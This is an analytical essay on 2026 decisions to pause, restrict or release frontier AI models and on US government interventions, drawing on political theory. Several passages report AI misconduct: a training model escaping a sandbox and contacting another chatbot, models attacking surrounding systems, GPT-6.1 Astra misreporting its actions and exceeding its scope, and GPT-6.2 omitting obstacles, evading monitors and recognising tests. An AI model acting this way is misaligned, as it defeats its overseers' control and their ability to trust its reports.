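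On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, roughly the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

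Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and resumed on 28 August. The company now wanted monitoring systems to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff would have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. The monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is a substantial cost for a company short of computers, and much more than the $4 million to $15 million that experts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought it had spent on computing to investigate the break-in.

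The company evidently went further than its rules required, since it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. Somebody there judged that the situation was no longer normal and that the written thresholds were not enough. Schmitt would recognise that judgement, although here it led the company to close a gate rather than waive one.

Outsiders disagreed about the motive. TechSpot complained that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown started or would end, and wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported that the government had asked the company to delay an earlier model, GPT-5.6, that June. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official in August as saying that OpenAI had informed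 the administration voluntarily. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that expects regulation has a good reason to act before anyone orders it to.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, believed it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Within about two weeks, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. OpenAI stopped first and Anthropic followed, even though a race is supposed to make each company afraid to stop alone.

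### Releasing Astra with some of its abilities locked

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other filters to back up the model's refusals. The company also built a test based on the July break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

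OpenAI released the model in stages. It gave a small group of testers the advanced hacking features first and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Everyone else would get a model that refused such work. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers received it on 3 September, that other paying customers would follow, and that users on the free or cheapest plans would not get it.

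OpenAI admitted that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), because a hospital looking for holes in its own network asks much the same questions as an attacker. In terms of the invented hospital case, OpenAI had decided in advance which engineers could use the model with its filters off.

The gate delayed Astra for less than a month after the first warning and then opened under OpenAI's own rules. The British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research tested the model's alignment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on their work. But OpenAI set the threshold, designed most of the tests and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

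### The pause of September 2026

Later in September, a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly closed environment found a configuration error, got limited access to the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause ended on 1 October, so it began on about 20 September. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September.

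OpenAI had kept a few internet connections open after July for purposes such as logging. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train frontier models without internet access until it had better safeguards. It also said it had found no easy way for an agent to get out without its monitors detecting it.

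OpenAI acknowledged in November that stricter safety requirements slow the release of new models, and a halt in training presumably does too. The company published its account of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. Outsiders who thought the repairs inadequate had no chance to say so before training resumed.

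### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra update in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model had not accurately disclosed its actions.

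The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. OpenAI has not made clear who decided to cancel the launch. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the framework leaves such decisions to the company's leaders.

This is the clearest example of a gate stopping a release that a company wanted. The timing was awkward because customers and developers were about to gather, yet OpenAI gave up the release rather than postponing it by a week. A sceptic could reply that the fault was also commercial, because few businesses will pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that is both unsafe and unappealing to customers, which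 is an easier test than holding back an unsafe model that customers love.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's own assessment rated the model Critical for hacking and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical risks. It was also the company's first public release to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. UK AISI and the firm Irregular tested its hacking skills, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested its knowledge of biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the blogger thezvi points out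 that OpenAI's tests showed little progress in biology since the previous Astra, while Sequitur's showed a lot.

UK AISI, an outside tester, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the model without the public version's guardrails, so the result shows how much depends on them but does not measure how well they work.

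The day after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its conclusions about a model's safety "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. That wording does not show whether the committee examined this model. The only publicly known review was therefore the company's own assessment and tests by outsiders who could not have stopped the release.

It is harder to establish whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That seems close to one of the two faults Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the new model was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Good scores are therefore weaker evidence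 of alignment, because the model may have behaved well in response to being tested.

Early users had mixed experiences. In a second post, thezvi wrote that the model was highly intelligent but tended to do more than the user asked, and called it "pretty misaligned". He also cited a benchmark on which it scored four times as high as the previous best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

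There is no evidence of an override here. GPT-6.1 may have done much worse than GPT-6.2 on the same measures, in which case OpenAI applied one standard to both. Or OpenAI may have read a borderline result more generously the second time, when a rival was about to go public and OpenAI had had nothing new to sell since September's cancellation. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' results side by side.

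### The five questions applied

The table leaves out Altman's dismissal because it did not concern a particular gate. Where the table lists "OpenAI", the company has not publicly said which person or committee decided.

| Case | Opened or closed | Who decided | Under what power | Outside review | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Opened | Microsoft | None that anyone has cited | None beforehand | Yes, with the public launch in 2023 |
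| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed | Altman, on Murati's account | Legal advice that the lawyer denied giving | Disputed | No later ruling on the dispute |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Opened, after hurried tests | OpenAI | Company policy | Testers without a veto | OpenAI promised to improve the process |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Closed | OpenAI | Company policy and discretion | None with power to reverse it | Yes, the largest run resumed on 28 August |
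| Astra's hacking features, September 2026 | Partly closed | OpenAI | Company policy | Testers without a veto | Planned to widen in stages |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Closed | OpenAI | Discretion | None before the restart | Yes, on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Closed | OpenAI | Company policy | None reported | Replaced on 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Opened | OpenAI | Company policy | Testers without a veto | Does not apply |

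The India test is the only confirmed override, and it was a small one. The closures all ended within weeks, and nobody outside the company had to approve the reopening in any of these cases. The table offers little support for Agamben's prediction, because nobody granted a formal waiver that could have outlasted the reason for it.

### Missing cases

Nobody knows how many waivers or overrides have stayed secret. The India test became public about a year and a half after it happened, because a former employee talked, and Microsoft at first denied it, whether sincerely or carelessly. The table should therefore not be used to estimate how often companies respect their gates. It also cannot support a comparison between companies, because nearly every row concerns OpenAI.

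The cases also took place in much milder conditions than those Schmitt had in mind. In 2026 OpenAI had rivals, investors and a conference to think about, and a pause of 11 days is much easier to accept when the expected cost is money. No AI company has yet had to decide whether to keep a gate shut while its country was fighting for survival, or while an attack that its model might stop was spreading through hospitals.

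The argument for opening a gate in such a crisis already exists. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. He immediately added that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". Nobody was attacking that week, so both the argument and the warning were easy to write.

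## What the United States government did with frontier models in 2026

The United States was at war with Iran for part of 2026, and its officials worried about China throughout the year, so they had stronger reasons to hurry than any AI company did. Their first big dispute was over how the armed forces could use a model they already had. From June onwards, officials also intervened in the release of new models.

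### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over how the military could deploy Claude, the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, as Hegseth demanded of every AI contract in his January memo. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

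On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to concede, and made two threats. He could declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut its products out of military contracts. Or he could get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make companies put government orders first. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other because Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

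On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and made the formal determination on 3 March. He did not carry out the other threat, and had less need to after OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers sabotage, unwanted functions and other manipulation by "any person". Much of the litigation depended on that difference in wording.

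A federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's order to the agencies on 26 March. The court ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August and made its injunction permanent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation invalid under the statute, and unconstitutional because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

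The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority did not think the Act required hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought it required malice, just as section 3252 did.

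FASCSA requires the government to follow certain procedures before it excludes a supplier. The Pentagon had not followed them, but the majority called this harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes. Dyzenhaus would probably call this a grey hole, since officials could ignore a protection in the Act without consequence. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of anything it said in public, so two courts had now disagreed about his motive on the same record.

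On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI against the company (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November, the administration argued that the case raised no legal question broad enough to justify a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,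 2026). For now, one designation remains blocked and the other remains in force.

The Pentagon's best argument is that soldiers may die if a model refuses a request in the middle of an operation. Hegseth had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Anthropic cannot change the model inside a classified network, but that hardly matters, because the effects of the company's training choices remain in the model.

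Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon was free to end the contract and buy something else. The designation goes further by letting the department tell its contractors not to use Claude in their military work either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had already dealt with the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery. The Pentagon also gave itself until 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products, a long time to keep software considered an urgent danger. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive.

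The Pentagon seems right that a buyer may insist on a product without the seller's conditions. Anthropic has the better case on the designation, mainly because Congress required notice and a chance to respond, and Hegseth gave neither. The ruling's wider effect may matter more than the contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that a law people associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can now apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

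The dispute was over limits on one customer's use of Claude, which was already on sale. It did not involve a release gate, so it is not evidence of whether officials would override a safety review. It is evidence about who decides, because each side had a veto and neither could make the other do anything. Hegseth could stop buying Claude and make contractors stop using it in work for the Pentagon, but he did not get Claude on his own terms. Amodei could refuse those terms but could not make the Pentagon remain a customer.

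The result also counts against ECAEF's prediction that Western AI companies will submit once a state decides that their technology is critical. Anthropic kept refusing, and by late June investors valued it at more than $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A defender could say that the state never seriously tried to make Anthropic submit, because OpenAI offered a substitute. A war in which only one company had a good enough model would be a harder test.

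### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models. According to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Washington had been discussing something like a Food and Drug Administration for AI. The order was partly a way of rejecting that idea. The review has three parts, according to the text in the Federal Register.

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of how good the model is at hacking.
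2. If the model is covered, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The length of the government's access was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

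The review is an unusual gate because it has no test for a model to fail. The classified threshold determines which models officials may examine, but the order does not specify when they should object to a release or what happens if they do. The 30 days end with a release to trusted partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long such partners may have exclusive access to a model. In principle, that exclusive access could last indefinitely.

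Section 3(c) contains a narrow disclaimer of licensing. It states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This prevents officials from using the order as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop them from using other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' statutory powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose 31st day had passed could not sue under the order.

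Early readers disagreed about where the White House AI order would lead. Kristian Stout, a scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but feared that classified benchmarks could turn a voluntary review into a gatekeeping regime that favoured established companies. NYU Stern viewed the benchmarks more favourably, because a mandatory system would also need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

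One part of the order promotes access by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, or Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched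 off both models for everybody.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had described it only orally. Somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that this exposed a few minor, known flaws that other models on the market could also find. The company added that nobody could launch a new frontier model if the government held everyone to that standard.

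This account comes from a company with a lot to lose, and the government has published nothing to compare it with. But Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with outside experts, including the US government. Fable had therefore been through roughly the kind of voluntary review the administration said it wanted, and Lutnick still had it withdrawn.

It is also unclear who raised the concern. An American company had taken it to senior officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Wall Street Journal named the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents computers to it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by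 S&P Global (2026). He said the department had assessed the risk itself, through CAISI.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited an export regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

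Both powers were hard to apply to the facts. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner. The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting people use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such access.

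Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the argument in more detail. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to their home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology to them. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights, which are the technology. The government's best reply is that the person might copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to a huge number of questions. But the same rules leave out compiled software, although a patient engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It would be strange if the remote possibility of copying mattered for Fable but not for compiled software.

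There was also a procedural problem. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. A month later, Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. His answer covered the rules for is-informed letters, but not those for the other power Lutnick had cited.

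Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he let a group of trusted partners, mostly American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, held talks with him and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, which allowed sales to resume. The same day, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

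In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The ban lasted 18 days, so judged by the ban alone, Agamben's prediction fails. But the promises have no published end date, and they cover models that did not exist when Lutnick wrote his letter.

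Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Whether his reading of the law was correct is still unsettled, and he or a successor could use it again.

### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners. It had told officials who the partners were. The company called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely in the following weeks. Altman wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

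OpenAI described a request and did not claim that any law required it to agree. But officials made the request while Anthropic's best public model was still switched off, and OpenAI could see what might happen to a company the government thought careless. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the route in the June order.

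Still, Altman may not have needed much persuading. He had publicly endorsed the June order, and OpenAI later chose on its own to release Astra early to trusted customers. Officials are also less likely to surprise a company that cooperates. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" suggests that the largest companies may even welcome rule by discretion, because they have access to the White House that small competitors lack.

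### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they discussed it with the large technology companies at the White House on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper models whose weights anyone can download would be exempt from the review, though the exemption was not yet final. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

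Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers saw the framework in advance, while open-source developers were largely left out, and that groups on the left and the right both wanted the text made public. The Center for American Progress quotes a definition of the models concerned as general-purpose ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If that is the working definition, it is much broader than the June order, which was about hacking, and its threshold will rise as models improve. Conner asked in October whether a company in the scheme may still share its models with foreign governments. The answer would affect the British institute that tests many of them.

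Critics call this licensing in all but name. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument as early as 26 June. It counted Fable and GPT-5.6 as two confirmations of its author's earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice. They are reasonable evidence, since officials held back one model by law and another by request within a fortnight, but both cases predate the framework. Showing that the framework itself is compulsory would require an example of a company that declined to take part and suffered for it, and nobody has publicly identified one.

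A developer who cooperates with a secret framework is in some respects worse off than one who applies for a licence. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, and appeal, while the developer cannot count on any of these. However, the developer can release the model anyway and risk the government's response, which a licence applicant cannot lawfully do.

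### The accord, the president and the Super Intelligence Force

In mid-September, when AI executives were asking for a slower pace and firmer rules, Trump rejected the idea. He wrote in a post, reported by Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is very close to Schmitt's theory of government, since it relies on a person's judgement where others would rely on a rule. But it was only a post, whereas the June letter came from a cabinet secretary who cited a statute and an export regulation, and nobody has shown that Trump made that decision himself.

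Two weeks later he signed the accord under which six companies police themselves, and called it a "constitution". The six are SpaceX, Nvidia and the four developers already mentioned. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for some of the promises. CNA reports that by the end of the year each company was to announce how it would monitor its models' alignment, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January. This is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but the promises concern how companies monitor their models and do not give an official the power to stop a release.

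The same meeting included a small example of the power to decide what counts as an emergency. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, which protects bank transfers and much else. The officials repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right, but deciding that nothing exceptional has happened involves the same judgement as declaring a crisis, and far fewer people will ask the official who makes that decision for evidence.

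On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Office of Personnel Management. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it answers to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them.

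The Super Intelligence Force's own powers are unclear. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what they would be. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the force's charter gives it the job of recommending better responses to incidents "under existing authorities". For now it seems to be a committee, but its members have considerable powers in their other jobs, so they could carry out a joint decision through the Pentagon's contracts or the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuits without any new law.

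Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. This is an argument for waiving safety gates, and like any argument based on a race, it has no natural end. He also expects rules to develop through discussion, as they did when banks worked out their risk models with the Federal Reserve.

The staff who test frontier models have meanwhile moved closer to the officials who make decisions about them. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office as well (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre has had no permanent head since the summer, when its second director of the year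 resigned; the first had lost the job within days. It has stopped publishing its test reports. Its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Kessler had cited the centre when he told Congress that the government makes independent assessments. But if the White House wants a model released or withdrawn, it will now find it easier to get an assessment that supports that decision, and outsiders no longer have the reports to check. Some people hope that the White House's attention will bring the centre more money, and it may.

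### How the discretion was used

The table leaves out the Super Intelligence Force, which has not publicly decided anything about a particular model.

| Case | Opened or closed | Who decided | Under what power | Outside review | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations, March | Neither, since they barred a supplier | Hegseth | Two procurement statutes | One court blocked the first, another upheld the second | One is still in force |
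| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Closed | Lutnick | Export control law, read in a new way | A customer's lawsuit and questions in Congress | Yes, on 30 June, in return for promises |
| GPT-5.6, June | Partly closed | OpenAI, at the government's request | None that OpenAI cited | None reported | OpenAI expected it to last weeks |
| Framework, August | Conditions on release | The White House and several agencies | An executive order that disclaims licensing | None that the public can see | No end date published |
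| Accord, September | Conditions on companies' own controls | Six companies and the White House | A voluntary promise | Auditors whom the companies hire | No end date published |

In every row that concerns a release, the government held a model back or attached conditions. The executive branch made these decisions with almost no published law to guide it. Congress asked questions afterwards, and the courts dealt mainly with procurement. As far as the public record shows, national security officials did not let dangerous models be released unchecked in 2026.

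That record is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. No federal statute required a safety review before release, so officials had no legally required review to waive. The companies wanted to sell their models, and a government that also wanted them on sale didn't need to act. In the Pentagon's dispute, the one time officials wanted more from a model than its developer would allow, they pushed hard against the developer's limits. By early December, no case had come to light of officials waiving a review for reasons of security or competition. But the framework is unpublished and the testing centre no longer reports its results, so officials could have waived a review without the public hearing of it.

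There is a good case that none of this was exceptional. Governments routinely choose their suppliers and control exports, and Congress wrote the statutes that Hegseth and Lutnick cited. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly, for instance to stop companies from selling chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce keeps those letters secret too. Secrecy is also easy to justify when a letter concerns a way of turning a public chatbot into a hacking tool. Mayer Brown similarly thought that Commerce had used its existing tools against what the department saw as a serious threat, and could still write more precise rules later.

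The objection is right that these actions were not an "exception" in Schmitt's sense, because they did not come close to suspending the legal order. Both men used written powers, one of them lost in court, and the government remained under the injunction.

It is less convincing when it calls these uses of power ordinary. An ordinary is-informed letter names a few customers in a few countries, while this one covered every foreign national and took a product away from Americans as well. An ordinary exclusion of a supplier begins with notice, and this one did not. In both cases officials stretched a power where its limits were untested, and got most of what they wanted before a court could settle whether it was legal. Germany's government used Article 48 similarly in 1932, for far worse ends, and its lawyers also insisted that they were applying the constitution.

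The comparison with chips suggests that the practice would be more ordinary if public rules followed the secret letters. Just Security notes that this has often happened with semiconductors, so other companies could eventually read what was forbidden. The framework might have served as those public rules for AI models, but in mid-October, four months after Lutnick's letter, only the companies that had been shown it knew what it contained.

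## What data on past emergencies show

To see what governments usually do in a crisis, researchers can study hundreds of other emergencies. A handful of decisions about AI models in a single year is too small a sample. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 125 national governments did so over Covid-19. *Contracting for Catastrophe* reports that about 90 per cent of countries now have a constitutional clause on emergencies, up from about 70 per cent at the end of the Second World War. The clauses have also come to list more grounds for invoking them. Drafters seem to have responded to Schmitt's point that nobody can foresee every emergency by lengthening the list.

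These figures show that emergencies are common, but a country that declares a two-week emergency after an earthquake has not made the exception its normal condition. Testing the theories requires knowing whether governments followed the rules, whether the emergencies ended, and how they affected the country.

### How often governments break their own emergency rules

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency from around the world and identified 115 (about 13 per cent) as unlawful. Their working paper of the same title (2021) describes three ways a government can break the rules: declaring an emergency unlawfully, ignoring the constitution while the emergency lasts, and keeping it going for longer than the constitution allows.

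In the data, unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Less predictably, breaches were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Governments may be tempted to bypass the additional veto, or breaches may be more likely simply because there is one more rule to break.

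Thirteen per cent would be surprisingly low if rules stopped counting whenever the stakes were high. But the figure doesn't measure how likely a leader is to break a rule that stands in his way. The study covers only declared emergencies, so it leaves out rulers who ignore the constitution without declaring one. A loose constitution also makes it easy to stay within the law, and many of the other 738 governments may never have wanted to do anything their constitutions forbade.

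The pandemic reversed one of these patterns. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful Covid emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. Unlawful behaviour was also more likely in countries with a better record on the rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses.

Spain shows how a democracy can end up in that position. In July 2021, more than a year after the country's first lockdown ended, its Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the government had imposed it under the wrong emergency clause. The government had used a "state of alarm", which ministers can declare on their own for 15 days. The court held that such severe limits on movement required a "state of exception", which parliament must authorise first. In Spanish law this is a legal regime with its own limits, not the suspension of law that Schmitt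 meant by the term.

A country with demanding rules and independent judges has more rules to break and more people who will notice violations, which may explain part of the result. An autocrat who can already close shops by decree doesn't need to declare an emergency, so he doesn't break any emergency clause. Comparisons of AI companies have the same problem, because a company with a vague safety policy will rarely violate it.

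### What prompts a declaration

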